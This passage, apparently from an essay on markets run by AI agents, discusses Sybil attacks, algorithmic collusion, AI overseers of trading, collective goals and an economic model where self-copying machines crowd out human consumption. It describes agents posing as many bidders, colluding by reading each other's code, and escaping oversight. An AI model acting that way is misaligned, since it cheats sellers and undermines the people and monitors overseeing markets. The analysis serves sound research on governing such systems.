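The theory also assumes that the auctioneer knows how many separate bidders there are. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, a company wins both spectrum licences for free by posing as two bidders. An AI agent could pose as fifty far more easily. Computer scientists call this tactic a Sybil attack.

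Tomašev and colleagues would require proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. Some systems confirm this by checking a person's links to people already verified, and one project, Worldcoin, scans irises. The requirement would stop Ben from collecting fifty budgets, though perhaps not from paying forty-nine neighbours for the use of theirs. It also wouldn't help in markets where companies bid. Gurney's licensing rule is another possible defence, since copies never become participants, but somebody would have to detect undeclared copies.

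### Agreements between bidders

VCG protects against a bidder who lies alone, but not against bidders who collude. If Ana values a slot at $10 and Ben values it at $7, Ana's agent wins and pays $7. But if Ana's agent pays Ben's agent $2 to bid nothing, both do better and the seller gets nothing.

AI agents may find such agreements easier than people do. Hadfield and Koh report that in simulations, independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices high, and that there is evidence of the same at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing spread there in 2017. Two agents might also read each other's code before acting, so each could promise to cooperate only with a program that will cooperate back. A company that sells agents to many competitors could also profit by making them good at keeping prices high together.

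Designers can respond with AI overseers that work as fast as the traders. Tomašev and colleagues propose that these overseers flag suspicious activity, that a second automated tier freeze transactions while it gathers evidence, and that people judge the hardest cases. The overseers would need records that nobody can alter. A reserve price also helps, since a seller with a reserve of $6 still gets $6 from Ana's agent. None of these measures stops a scheme that looks like ordinary bidding, and Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians applies again if the overseers run on the same model as the bidders.

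### A designer who doesn't know the bidders

A designer normally starts from a list of possible kinds of participant. According to Gurney, even automated mechanism design, which can discover unfamiliar rules, searches within a model of the participants that somebody supplied. VCG needs to assume less about participants than most mechanisms do, because honesty is best whatever values the bidders have, but it still assumes that each bidder is one person who wants the item for themselves.

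The rules will also cause new agents to appear. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits regularities in past behaviour, the faster others adapt and destroy those regularities. A reserve price based on last month's agents gives owners a reason to build agents that behave differently this month. Trials and testbeds such as *Diagon* let a designer revise the list, and a market can change its payments much faster than a legislature can pass a law. But with frequent revisions, the market's behaviour depends less on any one set of rules and more on whoever keeps changing them.

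### Whose goal an agent economy has

On the campus with the 8-unit limit, the goal of limiting use seems to belong to the university. The university sets the limit, can change it, raises the price when use goes over and receives the complaints when the van can't leave. If it lowers the limit to 7, the price rises above $3, the van stays uncharged and no agent tries to bring the eighth unit back. The agents pursue only warm libraries and charged cars. Paying them through a market doesn't give the market a goal, just as paying salespeople by commission doesn't give the commission scheme one.

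A mission economy is a harder case. Suppose the university pays agents to reduce the evening peak, and its software raises the payment whenever progress falls behind. One agent moves the laboratory freezers' work to the night, and another cools the library before lunch. When a heatwave rules out cooling the library early, the higher payment leads a third agent to find another method. Nobody at the university could have listed these methods in advance, so the university is not much like the maker of Pettit's look-up table. The system has the flexibility that makes Pettit's bottle-lifting robot an agent.

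The fact that the AI agents serve the mission only for money doesn't rule out counting the market itself as an agent. Many employees also serve their company's mission only for money, and Pettit still counts the company as an agent. It also matters little that outsiders chose the market's goal, since founders choose the goals of companies.

The mission economy lacks a company's ability to make decisions as a whole. A company's managers can notice that a method has failed and agree on another. In the mission economy, each agent notices only its own pay, and only the office that sets the payments compares the result with the goal. The goal-directed system is therefore the office together with the agents it pays, and the office could abandon the mission tomorrow. If the office were itself a program that people no longer supervised, we could still conclude from this argument that the goal lay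 in the office, but not that it was the university's.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe what it would mean for the agents themselves to acquire a collective goal. They use the example of a termite colony. It makes little sense to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony helps predict what it does. Following Dennett, they ascribe a goal to a group only when doing so is useful for prediction. They imagine AI moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each is programmed only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts. They call the subject speculative and were not aware in 2025 of any collective agency among advanced AI agents.

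By their standard, the mission economy would have a goal of its own if the mission predicted behaviour that the agents' tasks and payments did not. The simplest experiment would be to stop the payments. If the freezers go back to running in the evening, the payments explain the agents' behaviour and the goal was the university's. If the agents keep the peak down by trading favours among themselves, and replace any member that drops out, the collective is doing something that no rule rewards. Hammond and colleagues suggest that this could start with agents relying on one another until keeping the group going becomes part of how they do their tasks. They recommend extending causal tests of goal-directedness to groups, which Jørgensen and colleagues have since begun to do.

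Stopping the payments would not settle every case, because some results persist without being anybody's goal. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers can't always tell them apart from working machines. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, the whole economy consists of AI producing more AI, and people's consumption falls to zero. Assuming that this economy wants to grow would predict its behavior well, but no machine in the model needs to represent growth, and nothing coordinates the machines towards it. The mutants spread because they copy themselves faster, and their copying is funded through the price system that was supposed to steer them.

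If an economy of AI agents caused harm, it would not be obvious who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues recommend new laws, modelled on corporate liability and drawing on List and Pettit's work, that would treat a coordinated system of agents as a single accountable entity. This could help a victim who can't tell which of a thousand agents caused a loss, and the law wouldn't have to settle whether the system really has a goal. But the entity would need money to pay damages, and the people who set its rules and profited from it would have a strong incentive to blame the system. Such a law would work better if the office that wrote the mission were liable too.
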